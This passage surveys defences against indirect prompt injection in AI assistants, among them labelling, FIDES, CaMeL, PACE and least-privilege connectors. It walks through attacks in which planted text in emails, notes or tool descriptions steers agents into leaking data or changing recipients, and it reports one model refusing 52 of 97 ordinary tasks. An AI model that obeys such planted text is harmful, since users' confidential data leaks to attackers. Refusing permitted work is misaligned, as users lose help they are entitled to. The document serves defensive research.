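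A project sets a minimum level, and software removes anything below it before the model reads the results. For public repositories, the default minimum is "approved". Maintainers can raise the level of an outsider's bug report by labelling it, so the level can reflect a human review as well as the author's identity.

A label based on the sender's domain would mark a stranger's words as trusted once a colleague forwards them. A connector could instead treat every message with quoted text as untrusted, but that would mark most long conversations as untrusted.

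If twelve employees and one guest have written parts of a wiki page, the combining rule makes the whole page untrusted, even if the guest only corrected a typo. Labelling the page by its creator or latest editor instead could mark all of it as trusted, including the guest's text. Labelling each paragraph separately would be more precise, if the wiki records who wrote which paragraph. Even then, pasted text would carry the label of whoever pasted it.

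Confidentiality labels can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues note that people may have shared an email more widely than its recipient list suggests. A label based on that list would then be too strict. A label that is too permissive is more dangerous. If someone accidentally shares a salary sheet with the whole company, the label will let the assistant send the salaries to any employee.

Accurate records of origin don't help if an attacker has taken over a trusted account. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, acknowledges that the group's software would still label a compromised maintainer's comments as approved. The same would happen with comments from a trusted employee who is dishonest. Treating everything in a private repository as approved also approves any customer text that someone pastes into a private issue.

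A search index can lose labels that the original service had. If the index stores each passage with its access list but not its author, the software can check who may read the passage but not who wrote it. It must then either treat every passage as untrusted or guess which ones to trust.

### How FIDES handles a request

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context where possible. Suppose a user asks it to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event.

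The model calls the mail tool, and software around the tool labels each part of the result. The email bodies are labelled untrusted. The context is trusted because it contains only the user's request and the developer's instructions, but adding the bodies would make it untrusted. FIDES therefore stores them outside the context in variables, which are named containers for data. The model receives only the variables' names and any parts of the result that would not make the context's label more restrictive.

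The main model next sends the variables to a separate model that has no tools, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. The prompt limits the second model to a yes-or-no answer on whether any of the emails contains a meeting request. The answer is still untrusted because it came from untrusted text, but it can carry only one bit of information, so a policy can reasonably let the main model read it and act on it.

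If the answer is yes, the main model calls the restricted model to extract the date, time and guests into a new variable. The main model then calls the calendar tool with the variable's name in place of the details. Software fills in the contents without exposing them to the main model.

Before a tool call runs, a policy engine checks the label on the decision to make the call and the labels on the data passed to the tool. It can apply different rules to each. A policy for sending messages, for example, might require the decision and the recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the body.

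Planted text could still make the restricted model report a meeting that nobody requested, or choose the guests. If the user had asked for a summary, it could make the summary empty. But it can't make the main model search the mailbox and send the results to a stranger, because the main model never reads the planted text.

The main model can also open a variable itself. This makes the context untrusted, and the policies then restrict what the assistant can do next.

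### What the tests of FIDES found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an assistant without these protections carried out 152 attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off, because the model could still open the hidden text and obey it. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded.

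No attacks succeeded against the basic assistant either once it had labels and policy checks, so the checks provided the security in these tests. Hiding text in variables let the assistant complete more tasks without breaking the policies.

The perfect result also depended on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every data field that AgentDojo's attacks used, so no planted text arrived with a trusted label. A connector that labelled forwarded mail as trusted could not offer the same protection. The researchers also excluded attacks that changed only the assistant's text and triggered no forbidden action. That is reasonable for a test of the policies, but such an attack could still mislead a recruiter who relies on the assistant's assessment of a CV.

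FIDES also leaves a narrower route for leaks. It controls the data that the assistant sends, but an observer who can see which tools the assistant uses may infer something about the confidential data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the assistant had read confidential data.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, consider both this gap and the exception for yes-or-no answers hard to audit. When a policy lets a yes-or-no answer through, a reviewer cannot tell from the run whether it was harmless or a leak. The researchers designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label and the programmer must write each exception explicitly. They also give a computer-checked proof that secret data cannot change what an outside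 observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. An agent written in the language withstood all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### Over-tainting

Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources and carries the mark to everything derived from it. This is hard to do precisely with a language model, because any part of the context can affect the output. The safe choice is to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read, but a single untrusted message then restricts everything the assistant does afterwards, a problem called over-tainting. If Ben's assistant summarises a newsletter in the morning, the software may block it from emailing Chloe an unrelated report in the afternoon, because the newsletter is still in the context.

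Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo's tasks without any attacks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed:

| Environment | Basic assistant, no checks | Basic assistant, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Adding the checks made the basic assistant nearly useless in Slack. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic assistant with checks. It did worse on travel because the policies permitted many of the travel tools even in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead grew to 16 points. GPT-4o and o1 are now old, and current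 models would probably do better.

A better model would not fix every failure, though. Many of the banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment even if the user wanted it. Chang and colleagues identified the same difficulty for filters, and tracking the file's origin does not resolve it.

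A developer can reduce over-tainting by removing untrusted text from the context once the assistant no longer needs it, or by using separate sessions for unrelated tasks. Costa and colleagues also cite research on identifying which messages influenced an answer and regenerating it from those messages alone. A developer can also run a classifier on a document and relabel it as trusted if it passes. The guarantee then depends on the classifier, which can miss attacks, as one did with the EchoLeak email.

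Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists over-tainting among FIDES's current limitations. Developers can have the software ask the user for approval instead of blocking a call, but frequent requests may lead users to approve everything, as many did with the GitHub server. The framework can also be too permissive, since it treats data from a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it.

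### Following influence through a paraphrase

Conventional taint tracking follows data as a program copies it from one place in memory to another. TaintDroid, for example, used this method to monitor private data in smartphone apps. A language model may instead summarise or translate a passage in words that don't appear in the source, so searching an outgoing message for the original text would find nothing. Planted text can also change which tool the assistant uses without leaving a trace in the data it sends.

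FIDES doesn't need to detect a paraphrase, because it gives the model's whole output the combined label. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to establish which sources actually influenced an action. NeuroTaint examines the log of a finished run and builds a graph connecting outside sources, tool calls and saved memories. It stores labels alongside anything the assistant saves to memory, so it can link a document read on Monday to a report written on Thursday.

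For each sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint first looks for traces of earlier sources in the data the assistant sent. It checks for exact markers it added to the source text, shared strings of characters, and similar meaning. It also compares long documents piece by piece, since one planted sentence has little effect on the overall meaning.

If NeuroTaint finds no trace of the source, it asks another language model whether the assistant would still have made the same call with neutral text in the source's place. A "no" suggests that the source influenced the decision. NeuroTaint relies on that model for both the judgement and the estimate of how confident it is.

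Cai and colleagues built a test of 400 scenarios and designed half of them so that an outside source influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. Most of the misses involved repeated paraphrasing or retrieval from memory. The false alarms mostly came from outputs that merely shared a topic with a source, or that the model could have written from its general knowledge.

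FIDES, used as a detector on the same scenarios, found 108 of the 200 and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison favours NeuroTaint, because Cai and colleagues designed the test around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint is built to detect. FIDES is also meant to block risky actions, so it deliberately restricts some harmless ones. On two older benchmarks that measure only whether an agent did something unsafe, the two systems scored almost the same.

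These results came from runs with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the scenarios, NeuroTaint detected influence in only about 55% of those designed to contain it. The drop is probably partly because the stronger model resisted some attacks, which left no influence to detect, but the published figures do not separate these cases from NeuroTaint's misses.

NeuroTaint works after the event, so it can't recall an email that the assistant has already sent. It could help a company investigate an incident. The assistant's citations are a poor substitute because they can omit text that influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence that supports an answer from whatever influenced it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting any claim. In the EchoLeak and Slack AI attacks, the citations left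 out the text that had steered the assistant.

### Enforcement that does not depend on the model

A developer could also label data in the prompt and tell the model to be careful with anything marked "untrusted". This may lower the attack success rate, but the label has no effect if the model ignores it. In FIDES, software outside the model checks tool calls, so the protection works even if planted text has completely misled the model. CaMeL has this kind of protection too, and it also limits what untrusted text can do by planning before the assistant reads that text.

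*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that uses both approaches. The prompt tells the agent how to identify protected records and ask their owners for permission to share them. Separate software intercepts every attempt to write or share data, whether or not the agent has followed those instructions. It identifies record owners from sources such as email senders and document access lists.

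Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal mainly in simulations where language models played the attackers. These attackers tried to talk an agent into revealing private information, but did not use prompt injection. In one kind of attack, FlowSeal reduced the share of sensitive items leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%. The agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. These results support enforcing the rules outside the agent, but they don't show how well FlowSeal would withstand planted instructions.

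Labels supplied through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can serve either purpose, depending on how the assistant application uses them. MCP's maintainers describe the existing labels on tools as hints and recommend network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee. An application could still use such a label to mark a session as tainted after a tool has read outside text, and then require approval for later actions. A proposal by GitHub and OpenAI to add trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in March 2026.

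Microsoft and GitHub have tried a version of this. The GitHub MCP server can attach labels to its results, and an experimental feature of GitHub's command-line coding assistant combines them and checks some tool calls. This setup treats content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. It doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or any other MCP server.

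Even enforcement outside the agent can depend on a model's judgement. When an agent has read protected records and tries to message an unfamiliar recipient, FlowSeal uses a separate model to check whether the message reveals anything from those records. That model doesn't have access to the conversation, which makes it harder to manipulate, but it can still make mistakes. Without this check, FlowSeal would have to block harmless messages to unfamiliar recipients once the agent had read a protected record.

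## Planning before reading: systems that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

In FIDES, the main model can open a variable that holds untrusted text, and software then limits what the assistant may do. A stricter design never lets the main model read that text. The assistant chooses its steps from the user's request alone, and anything it retrieves later can fill in details but cannot add a step.

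### One model plans, another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content, and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

As in FIDES, the privileged model refers to untrusted text by variable names, but here it can never read the variables' contents. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email, the quarantined model summarise it, and the controller display the summary, without receiving the text of the email or the summary. The one exception is an answer from a fixed list, such as a category, which the controller can check before passing it to the privileged model.

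Planted text can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, or one that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website. One programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

### Sending Bob a document

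In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues identified another weakness in this pattern and introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using the paper's example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

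The privileged model turns the request into a small program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In words, the program is:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from the notes.
3. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name from the notes.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send the document to that address.

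An interpreter runs the program and, like FIDES, uses labels to track each value's origin and permitted readers. The address from step 2 is therefore labeled as coming from the notes, which other people may have edited. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool checks the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Someone might add an instruction in the notes to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger. But the privileged model wrote the program before the interpreter fetched the notes, and no step in the program opens the mailbox. The instruction might influence the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, which the interpreter uses as an address or a document name.

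Planted text can sometimes choose between steps the program already contains. If the user had asked to send the document only if the notes marked it as final, text planted in the notes could determine whether it is sent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this "branch steering" in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and distinguish it from adding a new step, which CaMeL prevents.

An attacker can do more harm by changing a value. If the quarantined model returns a stranger's address in step 2, the program still runs as written and sends the document to the stranger, which the dual-LLM pattern alone does not prevent. *SPA* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction, because a false address in the notes is enough.

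CaMeL's policy for sending email can stop a document from being sent to a stranger by requiring a trusted address, such as one the user has approved in advance. A policy can also require that the recipient be allowed to read the document, which the stranger would not be.

Planted text could also change the document's name, so that step 4 fetches a salary file. That file has its own list of permitted readers, and the second policy blocks the message if Bob isn't on it. If Bob is allowed to read the file, he gets the wrong document but learns nothing he couldn't have looked up.

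The same policies can also block a message that the user wanted to send. Bob's real address comes from the same notes as a forged one would, and he may have asked for the document because he can't open it himself. CaMeL can then ask the user to approve the message, but as usual, people may approve without looking. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledged that someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

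### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated environments, which Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. AgentDojo tests an attack by planting text in something the assistant will read during a task. Software then checks whether the assistant finished the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The version Peters-Gill and colleagues used has 35 attack goals, and pairing each goal with every task in its environment gives 949 combinations.

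Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo while testing systems of their own. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, compared it with an undefended assistant. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, and Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with its policies on and off. The ranges show differences between models:

| Rerun | Tasks | Completed without the protection | Completed with it |
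|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, three models | 63–76% with no defence | 35–60% with CaMeL |
| Zhou and colleagues | 21 Slack tasks, four models | 62–81% with policies off | 19–29% with policies on |
| Garby and colleagues | 16 banking tasks, two models | About 75% with policies off | 37.5% with policies on |

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version, which completed only 29 of the 97, though none of the 629 attacks succeeded. Both groups were comparing CaMeL with their own work, so they had less reason to tune it than its designers did. Still, both found that it prevents many tasks from being completed, and its policies account for much of the loss.

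Planning in advance lowers task completion even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on 112 multi-step professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among specialised agents. Giving each agent CaMeL with no policies lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's result before the tool returns anything. The researchers had to add a description of the result's format to every tool, and a company would have to do the same for any connector that doesn't supply one.

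CaMeL also uses more tokens. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The increase in output can be much larger when an assistant operates a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports about 1.6 times the input and 35 times the output. The planner accounted for most of the token use, probably because it had to write instructions for screens it had not seen.

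Garby and colleagues estimated how much protection planning alone would give, with the policies turned off, by sorting AgentDojo's 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool or a file that a program for the user's task would not use, so planning first should stop it. In the other 47, the program already contained what the attacker needed. If the user has asked the assistant to pay a bill, for example, the attacker only has to change the account number.

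### When the next step depends on what the assistant reads

Planning first works badly when the user wants the assistant to act on what it finds. If a support manager says "do what this ticket asks", the privileged model can't choose between a refund, a password reset and a reply, because it can't read the ticket.

Less extreme cases are common. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a service that tells the assistant to confirm an action by entering a code sent to the user's inbox. The assistant must follow that instruction to finish the task. *ActGuard* (2026) points out more generally that an early plan can stop fitting the task as new results come in.

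The privileged model could write a program that has a branch for every tool and uses the ticket's text to select among them. Garby and colleagues saw CaMeL do this with its policies turned off. One AgentDojo task asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools. Although the program was fixed in advance, anyone who could change the file could choose the assistant's actions, and two attacks succeeded this way.

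Policies block such attacks, but, as with FIDES, they also block the action when the file is genuine. Garby and colleagues' own agent can make an explicit exception and treat a particular file as trusted, which let it complete some tasks of this kind. Such exceptions also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded against it. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded the same case from what CaMeL is meant to prevent. Because the user has left the decision to whoever wrote the file, a record of where the instruction came from can't show whether the user would have wanted it.

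AgentDojo may understate how often advance planning interferes with an assistant's tasks. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks with two models and 3.75% with a third, while undefended assistants completed 63% to 75%. They don't separate failures caused by planning from other failures, but a company could not deploy an assistant that completes so few tasks.

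### Reading first, with fewer privileges afterwards

Zhou and colleagues let the assistant read and then decide what to do, but reduce its privileges as it reads. Their approach, language-based agent control, relies on types, a programming language's rules for how a program may use each piece of data. They use Haskell, where types also record whether code can affect anything outside the program, for instance by writing a file.

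The model answers a request by writing a Haskell program. Before the program runs, a type checker rejects it if it could do anything the developer has not permitted. The program can pass what it reads to another model call, which writes a new program under the same or stricter rules. A library also tracks labels while the programs run. Once a subagent has read a web page, it has only the privileges of the page's source.

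A subagent given a ticket could therefore decide which manual to consult and draft a reply, steps that CaMeL's privileged model could not plan in advance. The subagent still could not issue a refund just because the ticket asked for one.

With its policies on, the ELBA system completed 8 to 10 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. It took about three times as long to run, mainly because it calls the model again as new data arrives. With its policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 of the tasks.

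All four models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's standard Slack attacks even with ELBA's policies off, so the test couldn't be used to measure whether the policies made ELBA safer. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case by changing their software so that a subagent received the planted text as its entire task. These attacks succeeded 16% to 42% of the time with the policies off, depending on the model, but none of the 735 runs per model led to a violation with the policies on.

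Peters-Gill and colleagues had the same problem with a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. A perfect security score on AgentDojo's standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works if the underlying model is recent. Tests with other attacks can still be informative. In Li and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the most effective group of attacks succeeded every time against an undefended GPT-5.6-Luna.

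### Checking the plan before any tool runs

CaMeL applies its policies during the run, so it may search a mailbox and fetch several files before a policy blocks the last step. It also checks each tool call separately, whereas a company may want a rule about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before the assistant disconnects an employee's computer from the network.

Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT so that no tool runs until the whole program has passed a check. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of the routes that execution could take, then uses a model checker, which exhaustively searches the map for a route that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT describes it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program.

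CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The other six depended at least partly on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently open a file, so CaMeL's own checks remain in place. The two systems agreed on 59 of the 75 tasks that remained after excluding 22 that failed under both.

The researchers also wrote seven unsafe programs for an assistant that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The comparison was bound to favour CaMeLoT because the researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT makes advance planning more reliable and less wasteful, but it needs a program to check, so it doesn't help when the privileged model can't plan without reading the ticket.

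### Checking each call as it comes

PACE, built by Li and colleagues, lets the assistant read and plan as it goes, and checks each tool call immediately before it runs. PACE freezes the call's details, traces where they came from and lists what the call would change or reveal. It then compares these effects with a permission derived only from the user's request, so nothing in a ticket or a web page can widen that permission.

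On AgentDojo, PACE reduced the success rate of the most effective attacks from 48–100% to 0–8%, depending on the model, while its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended assistant. On AgentDyn, where CaMeL had almost completely failed, PACE completed 61% to 74% of tasks. The researchers also ran an automated search for attacks tailored to the defence, which succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it, although with so few targets the true rate could be as high as 11%.

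These are the best combined results of the designs discussed here. However, the tested version can let a blocked call through if the user's permission covers it, and the proof that untrusted text cannot influence a harmful call may not hold in those cases. On a smaller set of AgentDyn tasks with a different mix, PACE cut completion from 66.7% to 33.3%. The researchers also prepared descriptions of the tools and their effects for each benchmark, and a company would have to do the same for each connector.

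Comparisons with CaMeL also depend on the setup. In Li and colleagues' tests, the most effective attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL 28% and 36% of the time on two of the three models, whereas Zhou and colleagues and *SecureClaw* reported no successful attacks on it.

PACE handles tasks in which the assistant must discover the next step but the user has made clear what it may do. But an instruction like "Do what this ticket asks" gives the software little basis for setting a permission. An attacker could also use a broad permission, while a narrow one would block the customer's legitimate request. Someone at the company still has to decide what customers may ask the assistant to do.

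### Ways around the plan

Plan-first systems assume that everything the privileged model reads is trustworthy, including the tools' descriptions. *SPA* warns that a malicious description can mislead the planner before any tool has returned a result. Reviewing a new MCP server's descriptions is therefore important even if the assistant's planner never reads retrieved text.

These systems also trust the user's request, so they would accept an attacker's words submitted as that request through a link like those in SearchLeak and RovoBlast. CaMeL would turn those words into a program, and only CaMeL's policies could limit the damage.

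These systems can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained planted text. The first two agents handled it safely as data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

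The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data to the next agent separately and using software to keep tool output out of the instructions. In their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0% with the fix. On the professional tasks, the fix lowered completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. A company that connects an outside agent as a tool would need that agent to support the same separation.

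### Use in products

No major workplace assistant is publicly known to use CaMeL's full design. The closest published example from a large vendor is probably the experimental version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

Google uses a looser version of the idea in Chrome, where a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks the actions that Gemini proposes. Google says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it. Google Cloud describes the critic as isolated and says it also protects Chrome's auto browse feature. But the main planning model still reads web pages before it chooses an action, so planted text can influence the plan, and the protection depends on the critic recognising that something is wrong.

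## Giving each connector the least access it needs

A company that buys an assistant usually can't change how the assistant plans its work, but it can limit what the connectors reach. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its task requires. Planted text may still mislead the model, but the attacker can then use only the access the assistant has.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the least-access principle to which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the details of each call (such as the recipient), how much data the call returns, and how much authority an agent passes to a sub-agent. Switching a connector on or off controls very little of this.

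### Why connectors start with broad access

Connectors commonly get their access tokens through OAuth, a standard in which each service divides access into "scopes", or sets of permitted operations, such as reading calendar events. The user agrees once to the scopes the application requests, and the token normally lets the connector reach everything the user can within those scopes.

Developers have to choose the scopes before anyone makes a request, and an assistant meant to handle almost any request might need almost any scope. A missing scope interrupts the user's work, but an unnecessary one causes no visible problem until an attack. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan describes companies that typically give an agent every tool its role might need and leave them all available for every task.

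Scopes are also broader than many tasks require. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 218 apps that connect to Google, Trello, Slack or GitHub, and found that many needed only particular kinds of information from the data they could retrieve.

Some connectors request more than their own tools can use. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the least their tools required, and found six that were too broad:

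| Connector | Operations the requested permissions allowed | Operations under the smallest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors had permission to change and delete emails and events, although ChatGPT presented them as read-only. The model can't call an operation that the connector doesn't offer, so the extra permissions matter mainly if someone steals the token or the vendor later adds tools. This information dates from 2025, and the vendors may have changed the permissions since.

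### What MCP requires of a token

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026) makes authorisation optional. Servers that support it over the web should follow the specification, while those that run as local programs should take their credentials from the computer's settings.

The strictest rules limit where a token works. The assistant's client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token that isn't meant for it. If the server then calls another service, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token and not pass on the one it received. A token for the ticket server therefore shouldn't work on the mail server.

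Least privilege is only a recommendation. Clients "should" request no more scopes than they need, and the services that issue tokens "should" make them short-lived. A client can start with a few scopes and request more when a server rejects a call for lack of permission. It requests the new scopes together with the old ones so that other operations keep working, so an assistant's access can broaden within a day. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list, which the server's developer may not have kept narrow.

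Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says this revision of MCP clarifies established OAuth practice without adding fundamentally new concepts. That practice does little against indirect prompt injection. When planted text leads an assistant to search a mailbox, the token is genuine, the server is the right one, and the user has consented to searches. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found a similar problem in agent frameworks. Those it audited limit which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether a particular call is authorised.

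### Which records the assistant may read

A company can restrict a connector to certain sites, folders or repositories. This reduces what an attacker can steal, but everything in the permitted locations remains exposed, including to malicious text planted there.

Excluding outside mail from retrieval keeps out most of the people who could plant text in a mailbox. Meta suggests a less drastic version in which the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. Either way, the assistant can no longer answer many questions about customers and suppliers, and planted text can still arrive in forwarded messages or from hijacked supplier accounts. The company also has to exclude outside calendar invitations, or an attacker can use those instead.

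Software can also remove data before the assistant receives it. OAuthHub filters records, selects parts of them, anonymises them or combines them into totals. An assistant that counts complaints by product, for example, doesn't need customers' names. But someone has to work out in advance what data each task needs, which is hard for an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language.

### Which operations it offers

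In read-only mode, an assistant can't send mail, change a record or share a file. This restriction would have stopped the attacks that wrote stolen data into a Jira ticket and a GitHub pull request, but it would not stop data from leaving in a search query or a web address. PromptArmor also warns that a tool for reading email may download attachments to the user's computer, where a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the software that opens it.

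A developer who wants some write operations but not others can either remove the dangerous tools or keep them and refuse certain calls. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) argues for removal. The post is a developer's account of a server that connects assistants to Proton Mail. The server has three modes:

- "Readonly" provides no tool that can alter mail or files.
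- "Organise" lets the assistant file, label and draft messages, but leaves out the five tools that send them.
- "Full" provides everything.

The developer reasons that a persuasive email might get the model to drop a refusal, but the model can't use a tool it doesn't have. Removing the tool also takes it away from the user, and removing it from one connector achieves little if another connector can send messages.

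An assistant that has both a narrow tool and a broader one may choose the broader one even when the narrow one would do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. If the company wants the assistant to use the narrow tool, it has to remove the broader one.

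### For how long, and for which task

Short-lived tokens limit what someone can do with a stolen token. They help less against planted text, because the assistant can act on it while the user's own session is open. Granting access for one task and withdrawing it afterwards leaves the assistant with fewer permissions when it reads the planted text.

MiniScope limits access using the scopes that services already define. The assistant starts with no permissions and submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. Software outside the model then finds the minimum permissions those calls need and asks the user to allow them once, for the session, or always. The user can also refuse.

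Finding the smallest set takes some calculation because several scopes may permit the same operation, as they do for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. MiniScope gives each scope *s* a cost based on how many operations it permits, and sets *x*(*s*) to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

Σ cost(*s*) × *x*(*s*)

on the condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. The calculation and later checks added 1% to 6% to the running time. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the permissions instead, the commercial models found the best set in 70% to 83% of cases and the open-weight models in only 20% to 34%.

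Which set of scopes counts as smallest depends on how the developer sets the costs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the best set is unique. One scope might allow reading every calendar and another might allow editing a single calendar, and counting the operations each one allows doesn't show which is safer.

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, in which users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Language models generated the requests and played some of the users, so real people might behave differently. The evaluation didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops. MiniScope can't stop an attack that stays within a granted scope, so if the user has allowed the assistant to send mail, planted text may still change the recipient.

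*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) also limits the inputs to each tool call. A language model turns the user's request into rules about tools and their inputs, such as allowing the assistant to post on Slack only to the user. Ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. The language model can propose new rules as the assistant learns more, and a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, compares them with the old ones. Rules that only narrow what the assistant may do take effect at once, while any others need approval.

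In the Progent paper's example, a user asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Progent's initial rules allow only a search for that email. One task is to send a summary of recent emails on Slack, which requires more permissions, so Progent requests approval. One of those recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Forwarding it would also require more permissions, and the approver can refuse. Unlike a system that fixes its plan in advance, Progent can handle a request to follow the instructions in a message, but someone has to distinguish legitimate requests for more permissions from malicious ones.

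On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate against an assistant running GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user. The initial rules alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so they provided most of the protection. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, few enough for someone to read them properly.

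Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules and that Progent controls only tool calls. EchoLeak sent data out through an image address in the assistant's answer, which is not a tool call, so Progent alone would not block that route.

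### Where results may go

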